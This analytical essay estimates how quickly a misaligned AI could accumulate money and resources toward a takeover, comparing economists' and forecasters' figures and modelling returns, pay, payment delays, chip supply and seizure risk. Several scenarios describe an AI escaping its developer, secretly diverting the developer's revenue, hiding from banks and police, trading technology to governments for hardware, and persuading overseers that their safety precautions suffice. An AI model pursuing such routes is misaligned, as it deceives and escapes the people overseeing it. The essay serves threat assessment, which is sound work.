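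Some readers thought Kokotajlo had underrated disease, which devastated the populations of the Americas. He replied that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, that the defenders of the capital still had a huge army, and that disease didn't help Afonso at all. Kokotajlo isn't a historian and wrote the original essay without much research. He had read several history books by the time he gave the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, and his overall opinion had not changed.

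The argument is strong evidence that a force's initial wealth is a poor guide to what it can conquer, but weaker evidence that a takeover could happen in weeks or months. Cortés took just over two years, Afonso took about seven from when the plan was made, and the Spanish took four decades to complete their control of the Inca empire. An AI could send messages and make offers much faster than a sixteenth-century army could march, but its human allies would still need time to organise and to decide whether to trust it.

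Kokotajlo also argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that people might lose their ability to prevent a takeover before AI visibly affects economic growth. Speeding up the whole economy requires AI that is cheap enough to replace large numbers of workers, and companies need years to put it to use. But a single very clever AI might be enough to direct a political faction, even if it cost $1 million a day to run.

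Kokotajlo also imagines an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. If it earned $100 an hour, Shulman's wage for a skilled worker, it would lose $9,900 an hour (arithmetic) and, by the measures in the earlier estimates, could never pay for its own hardware. In the scenario, it still persuades the people in charge that their safety precautions are sufficient, which is all it needs to do at that stage.

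### Who pays the bill

Somebody still has to pay that $10,000 an hour. In the same scenario, a government has taken over the country's major computing centres to develop the AI. An AI that costs $1 million a day needs an owner willing to pay $365 million a year for it (arithmetic). Kokotajlo's examples show that an AI could become powerful without being rich, but not that it could do so without access to expensive equipment.

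Cortés also arrived with ships, horses and guns that somebody had already bought, and his allies supplied most of his army. An AI that had escaped from its developer would need a continuous supply of computing power as well. Running 1,000 H100s for as long as Cortés took to conquer Mexico would cost about $55 million at $3 per GPU-hour. That is a small amount for a government or a large company, but a large amount for any AI agent whose accounts are public in 2026.

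Allies could also provide the hardware. In the interview with Patel, Shulman suggests that a misaligned AI could offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in exchange for server farms, robots and people to build them. He describes the AI's knowledge as "maybe worth as much as the planet", far more than the range implied by his earlier estimate with Xu. Receiving hardware directly would spare the AI from finding customers, opening accounts and buying chips. But it would need a government willing to house it, and that government could take the hardware back until the AI could defend it.

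Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he thought an AI might get that help by posing as a group of humans. Shulman answered that a country might agree if it feared that a rival would accept the same offer. In his scenario, the AI would combine such offers with threats. He also compared AIs to the conquistadors, who let local factions do most of the fighting. If the comparison holds, the AI's allies would pay most of the costs, as Cortés's allies did.

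An AI could also take what it needed by force, and so gain wealth through conquest without needing it beforehand. For example, Robert Clive's victory at Plassey in 1757 brought the East India Company £2.5 million. But data centres are easier to damage than a treasury. They need electricity, cooling, replacement parts and people to maintain them, and an AI without robots would have to persuade, pay or threaten those people every day.

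## Sceptics' estimates

Sceptics of fast takeover often argue without numbers, and none of those discussed here calculates how long a misaligned AI would need to make $1 billion. Three of them have published figures about the wider economy. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, estimates how fast world output might grow after human-level AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing with his colleague Sayash Kapoor, reports how much people use AI at work. The economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated AI's effect on productivity over ten years. The times to amass a fortune given below are therefore calculated from figures meant for other purposes.

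Hanson is an unusual sceptic because he expects world output to double every few months or faster once AI dominates the economy. He doubts only that a single AI could capture most of that growth.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of economic history as three "modes", each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson's data come mainly from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who estimated past output from population by assuming that most people lived close to subsistence.

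To model the change from one mode to the next, Hanson combines the output of the old mode, x, with that of the new one, y:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is one, the two outputs add up. If a is large, the economy switches abruptly to the faster mode, and if a is close to zero, the change takes a very long time. The best-fitting value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. In this model, the second change is so gradual that industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. The table therefore gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, although world output doubles about every 15 years. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

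| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 |

Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years. If the next growth mode is 152, 246 or 144 times faster, Hanson calculates that its doubling time would be 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, respectively.

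The three results agree closely, but they depend on the choice of model. Hanson also tried adding four modes together, which fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for his preferred model. In that version the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. He then checked what each model would have predicted from data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000 and the preferred model predicted 22-fold, while the true figure was 37-fold. The preferred model, which produced the two-week estimate, did worse mainly because it put the change to industry too late.

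Hanson repeated the argument for a general audience in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He writes that the past two changes made growth 60 to 250 times faster, and that a similar change would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives 22 days to three months. His range fits much better with the 6.3 years in the older paper, which gives 9 to 38 days. In his 2023 blog post *AI Risk Again*, he writes "every few months or faster", which is consistent with starting from 15 years.

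Hanson has an economic reason to expect AI to cause the next change. About two-thirds of income in rich countries is wages, so a machine that could replace human workers would relieve the largest shortage in the economy, whereas even radical improvements in manufacturing would affect less than a tenth of American output. But his doubling times in weeks come from the historical pattern alone. When he modelled such machines directly, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, growth rose to only 45% a year, which doubles output every 18 months.

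Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern, though he finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that there is less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people might suppose. Hanson is also tentative, and the abstract of another version of his paper says the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century. In 2023 he wrote of "the next few centuries".

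The next table shows the calculated time for $1 million to become $1 billion if it grew only as fast as the world economy.

| World output doubles every | Time from $1 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 15 years (today) | 150 years |
| 18 months (Hanson's economic model) | 15 years |
| 3 months (history, starting from 15 years) | 2.5 years |
| 2 weeks (history, starting from 6.3 years) | 20 weeks |

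The last row is within a factor of two of the 86 days that Shulman's payback time implies for the same increase. An AI could get rich this quickly in Hanson's future without being especially good at business, because Hanson expects the wealth of anyone who owns land or machine-making businesses to grow about as fast as the economy. A thousandfold increase in the AI's money would therefore leave its share of the world's wealth about the same.

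### One venture against the rest of the world

For an AI to take over by getting rich, its share of the world's wealth has to rise. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a 2017 post, Hanson describes a scenario he considers unlikely, called "foom", slang for an explosion in one AI's abilities. A small team finds a big improvement to its AI, and the AI then helps to find more. Within hours to months, it becomes better than the rest of the world put together at stealing resources, at innovating, or at some combination of the two. Hanson stresses that very intelligent machines, or very fast growth in a world full of them, wouldn't imply this scenario.

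The AI's share of wealth grows at the difference between its own growth rate and everybody else's. An AI venture might start with a thousandth as much wealth as the rest of the world, which doubles its wealth every three months. If the venture grows twice as fast as the rest, it catches up in two and a half years. If it grows 10% faster, it takes 25 years. To catch up within three months, it would have to double its wealth about every eight days, 11 times as often as everyone else (our calculation). Hanson argues that no single venture is likely to have such an advantage, because most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy and other ventures soon use them too.

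Hanson's *AI Risk Again* lists what would have to go right for the AI. It would have to keep its key innovation from competitors while it grew, and coordinate its own operations, which would soon be larger than those of any existing organisation. It would also have to be an agent with its own plans, and its owners' tests would have to miss the problem. Hanson doesn't mention that secrecy would limit the AI's income, since a venture can't sell access to an innovation it won't let anyone else use.

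He adds that in earlier transitions large parts of the world grew together. One reader objected that small groups have come to dominate before, since modern humans began as a few thousand people in East Africa and industry began in Britain with a few million. The objection is fair about the size of the groups, but their expansion took centuries or longer, so it is no precedent for a takeover in months.

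Hanson expects AIs to take some money for themselves. He compares them to the leaders of organisations, who already collect "rents", meaning gains at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. He thinks people would remain rich even if AIs took two or four times as much, and that an occasional AI coup inside one company would do little harm to the rest of the world. These rents would count as controlled funds, but Hanson doesn't say how large they are today. His conclusion depends on AIs in different companies not pooling what they take. If thousands of them did, their combined fortune could be enormous even if each company were small.

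### The reply to Hanson

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, written within days of Hanson's 2023 post, rejects his use of historical trends. It gives the example of asking whether a 100-megaton nuclear bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. One would answer by working out the effects of the blast, and the slower pace of past economic transitions would be irrelevant. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that one should likewise predict what a superintelligence would do from its capabilities.

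The reply to the point about competition is that being superintelligent "lets you create your own super-productive economy from scratch". An AI with its own economy would need no customers, and its competitors' knowledge wouldn't matter.

Hanson answered in the comments that this assumes the result, because an AI becomes vastly more intelligent than all others only after it has outgrown them. Its superintelligence therefore can't explain why its owners failed to notice or stop its early growth. Another commenter replied that owners might easily fail to do either, since developers have no good measure of which abilities are dangerous and no automatic way to stop a training run that produces them. Hanson thought a company would notice soon enough if customers were leaving, because businesses track revenue in great detail.

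Revenue would be a poor warning of the kind of AI in the takeover scenarios. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's sales would presumably look fine until it was too late to stop Agent-4. Hanson's point about timing is stronger. An AI would have to earn, steal or borrow its resources in the early stage, before it could draw on an economy it had built itself.

An AI would also need time to build its own economy. With existing technology, Binder's automated economy doubles only about once a year, so an AI that wanted one within weeks would need radically better technology. The reply's author expects such an advance and thinks a superintelligence could work out how to engineer almost anything from very little data. The two sides disagree about this more than they disagree about markets.

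### Adoption over decades

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different case for slowness in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they think people can keep control of it as a tool. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, sets out the four steps in their account. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into a useful product, people and companies adopt the product, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit it. Each step takes time, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

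In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives figures for the third step. About 40% of American adults use generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and he estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The productivity range follows from the range of hours if an hour of work with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it (3.5% × 25% = 0.875%). Usage has probably risen since he collected these figures.

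These estimates can serve as a rough limit on possible earnings. If the whole world used AI as much as Americans did, and labour received two-thirds of a world output of $100 trillion, AI would add between $83 billion and $580 billion a year. A seller could make $1 billion by capturing about 1% of the lower amount. Nobody could make $1 trillion in a year, because that exceeds all users' combined gains. Slow adoption is therefore a good argument against an AI earning trillions within months, but it doesn't prevent one from earning a billion.

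Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to stay cautious wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its example is the social network X, which released an untested update to its built-in AI, Grok. The AI called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, then put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. If some adopters are this reckless, the caution of the others may not slow adoption much.

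A few bold adopters matter less as the sum grows. To make its first million, an AI needs only a handful of customers who don't ask many questions, but to make a trillion it would have to sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which have more to lose. The Grok example also involves a free chatbot, and it is easier to get people to use one than to get them to hand over money. Andon Labs was bold enough to let Luna run a shop, but the AI was not yet good enough at the job.

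The AI Futures Project says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about what AI will become. It expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, after which arguments based on the limits of earlier models would no longer apply. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, makes the related objection that AI won't necessarily go on behaving like past technologies, even though its effects may well be gradual at first.

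Narayanan would answer that adoption limits innovation too. He argues in his slides that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If he is right, an AI hiding from the authorities would be at a disadvantage in business because it would get less practice with real customers than a legal competitor. If an AI could learn to run a business mainly by thinking or by practising in simulations, this limit would largely disappear. The essay's estimate of "decades" assumes that AI has to learn by doing.

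### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The lowest well-known estimate of AI's economic effect comes from Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He calculated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. About 20% of work tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on these tasks at 14.4%, and 4.6% × 14.4% is 0.66%.

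Acemoglu's estimate depends almost entirely on the 4.6% share of tasks. With the same saving on half of all tasks, the gain would be 7.2% (our calculation). He took his cost savings from experiments with early chatbots and wasn't describing AI that could replace workers in general, so his figure can't be used to estimate how fast such an AI could earn money.

Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66% productivity gain over a decade also looks low. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, that is roughly $200 billion a year, and Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was nearly a quarter of that by May 2026, two years into the decade. Sales are an imperfect measure of productivity, since some customers are abroad and others may be paying for experiments that never save them anything. But it would be surprising if customers spent this much, and increased their spending so much each month, on something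 with as little effect as Acemoglu predicted.

### Specialists and rival AIs

Some sceptics accept that AI will become extremely capable but expect different systems to be best at different things. Today's chess programs, for example, easily beat general-purpose chatbots at chess. If specialised systems keep this kind of advantage, a misaligned AI that tried to make money by trading, programming or hacking would face specialised competitors in each market, both human and artificial. On this view, an AI's power depends on how much better it is than everybody else, so improvements that all AIs share don't bring it closer to control.

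A takeover may require strategy, persuasion, engineering, hacking, scientific research, controlling machines and managing large organisations. If these seven abilities were independent, the chance that a randomly chosen agent was in the top 0.1% at all of them would be 0.001^7, or one in 10^21. But they aren't independent. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, and a developer that improves a general-purpose model usually improves many abilities at once. Defenders of the argument reply that children also improve at everything between the ages of 10 and 20, yet still specialise as adults.

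The argument is stronger against takeover than against enrichment. Like most rich people, an AI needs only one marketable skill to earn its first fortune, and it can then hire specialists or run specialised programs for the rest. Sceptics would reply that its competitors can do the same, which leaves open Hanson's question of how one AI gets ahead of the others.

Rivals also make it risky to wait. An AI that planned to save money quietly for five years might be overtaken after one year by a newer, stronger model with different goals. It might then act too early and fail, and governments would respond with more monitoring and better security, which would make it harder for the next AI to succeed. A critic could answer that if AIs are overtaken this quickly, the newer ones may soon be strong enough to succeed anyway. The argument includes no growth rate or income, so it doesn't imply any particular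 time for an AI to amass a fortune.

### Getting rich by honest trade

Another group of sceptics thinks AIs could easily become far richer than people, and sees this as a reason not to expect a takeover. They argue that an AI that can earn a fortune legally has little to gain from a violent attempt at control, which might fail. A billionaire doesn't rob minimum-wage workers, because they have little worth taking and pose no threat. A rich AI would also want secure property rights, because without them other AIs, including newer and possibly stronger models, could take what it owned.

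In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models part of this argument as a game. A superintelligence that cares nothing for people wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or take a further loss to punish it, for example by cutting off its electricity or computing power.

In a version of the game with invented payoffs, the AI gets 6 from trading, 10 from stealing without punishment and −5 from stealing and being punished. People lose 8 if they accept the theft and 3 if they punish it, so they would punish it. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If people lost 9 by punishing the theft, they would accept it and the AI would steal. Thompson's basic game assumes that people always know who the thief is. With these payoffs, if they caught the AI less than about 27% of the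 time, stealing would have a higher average payoff than trading. An AI that could secretly divert money from its developer, as Karnofsky imagines, might well be caught that rarely.

Thompson then assumes that people can't punish the AI. If they can move to the territory of a rival superintelligence, each AI has a reason to limit what it takes. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep producing, as a sensible autocrat would, so that it can take more next year. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity can't steal goods that don't exist yet, and people could refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it paid in advance. In his model, the worst outcome requires an AI that doesn't care about the future and that people can neither punish nor escape.

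If people can't escape, though, the AI already rules them, so Thompson's argument for that case is about how well people would live after a takeover. Only the threat of punishment, and to some extent competition between AIs, gives an AI a reason not to take control.

His model also assumes that people keep making something the AI wants. In a fully automated economy like Binder's, robots would mine the zinc, and an AI would lose little by driving away the human miners. Supporters of honest trade reply that people could still live on investments and pensions, which AIs would respect to preserve the legal system that protects their own property. Retired people already depend on a similar arrangement, but they live among voters who expect to retire one day. It is less clear that AIs would expect to end up in a human pensioner's position, although older AIs might fear being replaced by newer ones.

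The first half of the argument also has a problem. Competition would push down the price of AI labour, as it would for Karnofsky's copies, and the profits might go to customers and hardware owners. Supporters of honest trade offer no wage, market size or timetable to show that the AIs would end up with the money.

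## Which assumptions produce the gap

Shulman's figures imply that an AI could turn the price of one chip into $1 billion in about four months, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. Part of this gap exists because these estimates measure different quantities. The table compares the main estimates. Entries marked "implied" are calculated from the author's inputs.

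| Estimate | What it counts | Starting point | Income per copy | Returns to scale | Time stated or implied | Does the AI control the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes | Copies of one AI | About 300 million copies | Not given | Not given | None | Only what it diverts, or earns after escaping |
| Shulman, 80,000 Hours | Wages earned per chip | One $30,000 chip | $100 an hour | One, while AI workers are scarce | $1 billion in 130 days (implied) | No, the chip's owner does |
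| Xu and Shulman | Value of stolen weights | One copy of the weights | Not used | Not used | One sale, no date | Yes, if the buyer pays |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Total output | An economy that buys AI workers | $3.65 an hour (implied) | One, if other capital grows too | Thousandfold in 26 years (implied) | No |
| Binder | Industrial output | Today's industries, fully automated | $30 an hour per robot | One | Thousandfold in 10 years (implied) | No |
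| Ånestrand | Rogue AIs | A model anyone can download | $7.50 an hour (implied) | Near one until hardware runs short | 100,000 AIs by November 2026 | Partly, since people take a share |
| AI 2027 | Investment in robot factories | A company's existing hardware | Not given | Not given | "Trillions" in 2028 | Nearly, since officials follow its advice |
| Hanson | World output | An economy run by AI | Not given | Not given | Thousandfold in 20 weeks to 15 years (implied) | No |
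| Narayanan and Kapoor | Use of AI at work | Current use | Not given | Not given | Decades | No |

Changing one case step by step shows how much each assumption matters. This section starts with Shulman's numbers because they are the most complete. Each copy runs on a $30,000 chip, earns $100 an hour and costs nothing to run, so the payback time is 12.5 days. The AI owns everything it earns and spends it all on more chips, so its wealth grows a thousandfold in 86 days. The times calculated from this case are not published forecasts.

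### When each extra copy earns less

In the starting case, the thousandth copy earns as much as the first. If total income instead rises as the number of copies to the power ε, 1% more copies bring in about ε% more income.

Call the number of copies C, and the number on the first day C₀. At first, the copies earn enough to double their number in one payback time, P, so the AI adds C₀/P copies a day. When there are C copies, total income is (C/C₀)^ε times what it was at the start, and the AI can add that many times more copies a day:

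dC/dt = (C₀/P)(C/C₀)^ε.

Now write x for C/C₀, which is how many times the population has multiplied. Dividing both sides by C₀ gives

dx/dt = x^ε/P, or x^(−ε) dx = dt/P.

Integrating from the first day, when x is one, gives

(x^(1−ε) − 1)/(1 − ε) = t/P,

and solving for x gives

C/C₀ = [1 + (1 − ε)t/P]^(1/(1 − ε)).

As ε approaches one, this becomes the exponential growth of the earlier formula. When ε is lower, each doubling takes longer than the one before. At an ε of 0.5, the first doubling takes ten days and the tenth takes 234.

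| Returns to scale (ε) | Tenfold growth | Thousandfold growth | Millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 days | 86 days | 173 days |
| 0.8 | 37 days | 186 days | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 54 days | 2.1 years | 68 years |
| 0.2 | 83 days | 10.7 years | 2,700 years |

Returns to scale matter little to estimates of how fast an AI could multiply its money by ten, since the whole range of ε changes the time by a factor of three. For millionfold growth, the same range gives times from six months to longer than most civilisations have lasted.

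A constant ε is unrealistic because returns depend on how big the AI is compared with its market. Suppose customers spend a fixed total on some kind of work, and the AI's copies do a share s of it. If the AI adds 1% more copies, the supply of work rises by s% and the price falls by about s%. The AI's income therefore rises by about (1 − s)%, so ε is 1 − s. That makes ε 0.99 when the AI has 1% of the market, 0.5 when it has half, and 0.2 when it has four-fifths.

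One example is a market in which customers spend $100 billion a year on work that initially costs $100 an hour, and the AI's rivals never change how much they sell. Starting from one chip, the AI reaches $1 billion in 134 days, only four days later than if the market were unlimited. But it needs 10.6 years to reach $1 trillion, because even a seller with every customer would take in only $100 billion a year. So someone who accepts Shulman's wage and someone who thinks demand is limited could nearly agree on the time to $1 billion but differ by about a decade on the time to $1 trillion.

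Returns to scale also determine how much the number of copies matters. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies are roughly a hundred times the "millions of instances" that Amodei expects, before adjusting for the higher speed of Amodei's instances. A hundred times as many copies earn a hundred times as much if ε is one, but only 2.5 times as much if ε is 0.2.

### Evidence from token sales

Shulman gave his figure of one-fifth for the computer industry's past returns from memory, but there are newer data on the market for AI itself. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests on to hundreds of AI models. Several companies often sell access to the same open model there at different prices. A comparison of these companies' daily sales found that a 1% lower price went with about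 1.11% more tokens sold.

With a price elasticity of demand of 1.11, a company has to cut its price by about 0.9% (1/1.11) to sell 1% more tokens, so its income rises by only 0.1%. That puts returns to scale (ε) at about 0.1, at which thousandfold growth from the starting case would take 19 years.

The estimate is rough, and its margin of error allows any ε from below zero to about 0.35. Demirer and colleagues call it preliminary and can't fully rule out that demand also affects prices. OpenRouter's software also routes many requests to providers based partly on price, so some of the measured response doesn't come from customers' decisions.

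The figure is also surprisingly low for companies selling an identical product. A small seller that undercuts its rivals ought to win many of their customers, which would put ε close to one. Perhaps customers take longer than a few days to switch, which would make it harder for an unknown AI to build a large business within weeks.

Demirer and colleagues expect the whole market's response to price to be "substantially smaller" than a single provider's, because some of the sales a provider gains by cutting its price come from other providers. If a 1% price cut raises the number of tokens sold across the market by about 1% or less, the industry can't increase its total income in the short run by selling more tokens. The imaginary market with fixed spending therefore describes a period of a few weeks or months fairly well.

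Over a few years, ε is very different, at about one. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 9.5-fold, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annual recurring revenue grew tenfold, from $2 billion to over $20 billion. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, believes that more computing power would have brought in customers even faster.

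She has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI raises money to buy computing power. The models also improved a great deal in those two years, and many businesses learned to use them, so OpenAI would probably have earned more even with the same capacity. And gigawatts measure electricity, not computation. If each watt did twice as much computing in 2025 as in 2023 (an invented figure), ε would be 0.78.

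The two results are compatible because Demirer and colleagues measured what happens from day to day, when models and customers' habits barely change, while OpenAI's figures include two years of changes in both. An AI trying to earn a large sum within weeks would face the short-run market. If it could wait, the market would grow in the meantime. In the imaginary market, going from $1 billion to $1 trillion takes 10.2 years if spending stays at $100 billion a year, but 2.3 years if spending triples every year, as OpenAI's revenue did.

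### Pay per copy

Growth time is inversely proportional to what a copy clears per hour. At $10 an hour instead of $100, a thousandfold increase takes 2.4 years. At the 69 cents that the blog-writing agent might clear on its own chip, it takes 34 years, even if the chip never wears out. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that some executives, financiers and AI researchers earn more than $1,000 an hour, a rate that would reduce the time to under nine days.

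Needing more hardware per AI worker slows growth, just as lower pay does. Shulman told Patel that early AIs might make up for their weaknesses in numbers, with thousands of runs of a weaker model equalling one human worker. If an AI worker earning $100 an hour needed ten chips instead of one, the payback time would be 125 days and thousandfold growth would again take 2.4 years.

An unknown seller might have to accept lower pay than an established one with the same abilities. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same test scores, yet by December 2025 they accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens sold on OpenRouter. The tests may miss real differences in quality, or customers may pay extra for a known brand, privacy and support, none of which an escaped AI could easily offer. If it had to give the same discount, its copies would earn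 $13 an hour and thousandfold growth would take 1.8 years.

Pay would also fall as other AIs caught up. According to Demirer and colleagues, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, or by half every 73 days. If a copy's pay fell at that rate from the first day, thousandfold growth would take 180 days instead of 86, and the AI's wealth could never grow more than about 4,700-fold because chips bought later would earn too little. With an initial payback time of 30 days, growth would stop at 34-fold.

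This calculation is too pessimistic if the AI can use the same technical improvements that made its rivals cheaper. In his interview with Patel, Shulman used eight months as the time it takes for better software to double what a given amount of hardware can do. If the AI's own software improved at that rate, a thousandfold increase would take 128 days. The result still depends on a fast start, because an AI whose abilities stay the same has only a limited time to sell them before somebody else offers them for almost nothing.

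### Waiting for payment

In the starting case, customers pay immediately. The AI's hardware takes 242 days to grow a thousandfold if they pay 30 days after the work is done, and 356 days if they pay 60 days after.

Late payment most affects AIs that would otherwise grow fastest. At $10 an hour, a 30-day delay adds only 25% to the time needed for thousandfold growth. Shulman thinks an AI with far more training than any person could plausibly be worth 4, 8 or 16 times a typical worker with a graduate degree. If that means $1,600 an hour, thousandfold growth takes five days with immediate payment and 92 days with a 30-day delay. Because the delay accounts for most of the time at very high pay, an AI that sells to businesses on ordinary terms would need about three months, however capable it was. To grow faster, it would have to find customers who pay in advance or earn its money by trading.

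### The supply of chips

At $30,000 each, $1 trillion would buy 33 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at that time. If an AI bought every chip these five companies didn't own, it would have 5.8 million H100-equivalents, worth $174 billion at the same price.

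It would have to get the rest from new production. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate from 20 million at the start of 2026, a buyer that took every new chip would need 13 months to collect 33 million, and one that took a tenth of them would need just over three years. More money would shorten these times only if it made production grow faster.

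Shulman told 80,000 Hours that companies making complex products have expanded by 30% or 50% a year for many years, and that chipmakers could expand faster but hold back because a new factory is a risky investment. In 2023, TSMC said that AI chips brought in 6% of its revenue and that it expected this share to reach only the teens within five years, a forecast Shulman considered too low. He also blames a shortage of skilled staff, which AI engineers could relieve. The growth that Epoch AI measured is much faster than 50% a year, though some of it comes from better chips, not more factories. Existing evidence gives less support to an expansion ten times faster than today's, because nobody has seen chipmakers build with guaranteed demand and unlimited engineers.

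Chip supply hardly affects smaller sums. An AI with $1 billion needs only 33,000 chips, or one in every 600 sold by the end of 2025.

### Seizure and frozen funds

Suppose that each time an AI's wealth doubles, there is a 10% chance that the authorities find the AI and take everything. Going from $30,000 to $1 billion takes 15 doublings. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.9^15, or 21%. Reaching $1 trillion takes 25 doublings, which lowers the chance to 7%.

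The 10% figure is invented, and nobody has enough cases to measure it. It shows that a risk that looks modest at each step can make most attempts fail. If ten AIs tried independently, there would still be a 90% chance that at least one reached $1 billion. But their chances wouldn't be independent, since banks and police would learn from the first one they caught.

Partial losses do much less harm than the risk of losing everything. An AI that loses 10% of its holdings at every doubling takes 102 days to grow a thousandfold, compared with 86 days without losses. Freezing part of a thief's haul also causes only a short delay if the thief can reinvest the rest at Shulman's rate. Companies froze about half of what thieves took from Binance, which would set such a thief back by one doubling, or nine days. The BNB Chain thief kept only a fifth, which would mean a setback of 20 days. Frozen funds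 matter far more to an AI that depends on theft alone, because it would have to find another victim of the same size.

If the risk of seizure depends on time instead of size, slow earners are the least likely to reach a given sum. With a hypothetical 5% risk each month, an AI that needs 130 days to reach $1 billion has an 80% chance of getting there. One that earns $10 an hour needs three and a half years and has an 11% chance.

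### The share an AI could divert

An AI that stays with its developer doesn't need customers of its own, but it gets only what it can take unnoticed. OpenAI, for example, has annual revenue of $20 billion, a thousandth of which is $20 million. If revenue kept tripling every year and the AI took a thousandth of it, the AI would have $1 billion after 3.7 years. By then OpenAI's revenue would be over $1 trillion a year, which is hard to believe. If the AI could take a hundredth, it would need 1.7 years.

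The diverted share therefore affects the estimate about as much as pay per copy does for an independent AI, though there is even less evidence about the share.

### Ranking the assumptions

The next table changes the starting case in one way at a time. It covers growth from $1 million to $1 billion and from $1 billion to $1 trillion separately, and assumes that no customer owes the AI money at the start of either stage.

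| Change to the starting case | $1 million to $1 billion | $1 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 days | 86 days |
| Customers spend a fixed $100 billion a year | 90 days | 10.2 years |
| The AI can buy only a tenth of new chips | 86 days | 3.1 years |
| A copy earns $10 an hour | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Customers pay after 30 days | 242 days | 242 days |
| The AI loses 10% of its holdings at each doubling | 102 days | 102 days |

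Up to $1 billion, pay per copy has by far the largest effect, followed by payment delay, while market size and chip supply make almost no difference. Above $1 billion, market size has the largest effect, followed by chip supply, pay per copy and payment delay. Partial losses have little effect at either stage, though a high enough risk of total loss would outweigh everything else.

This order depends on how much each assumption changes. Pay of $10 an hour is still over eight times what the blog-writing agent took in, and a market of $10 billion would stop growth ten times sooner than one of $100 billion. The effects also don't simply multiply. If copies earn $10 an hour and customers pay after 30 days, going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three years. But in a market fixed at $100 billion, going from $1 billion to $1 trillion takes ten years at $100 an hour and only twelve at $10, because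 the size of the market already limits the AI's income.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts people can look up or measure. Companies know how long their customers take to pay. Chip sales are public enough for Epoch AI to estimate them, and analysis firms trace stolen cryptocurrency between accounts. Better data on any of these would narrow the range for everyone, whatever they believe about AI.

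Economists can partly measure returns to scale. They could repeat Demirer and colleagues' study over months instead of days, measuring finished work instead of tokens. But that would only show the returns for current models. The rise in returns that Shulman expects depends on AI learning to do many more jobs, so someone who doubts that it will has no reason to expect the same rise.

Pay per copy also has a part that researchers can measure, which is what today's agents earn. So far, they earn very little. Shulman's calculation instead uses $100 an hour, the wage of a skilled professional, because it assumes that AI can do a skilled professional's job. A critic who puts the figure at $5 usually disagrees about what the AI can do rather than about wages. Any estimate of the risk of seizure likewise depends on an assumption about how well the AI can hide from banks and police.

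The reply to Hanson assumes that the AI could build an economy of its own. Of all the assumptions, this one depends most on how capable one thinks the AI would be. The AI would then make its own chips, and market size and late payments wouldn't slow it down. Data about existing businesses can't test this assumption. Evidence about how fast AI can develop and build new physical technology would be more relevant.
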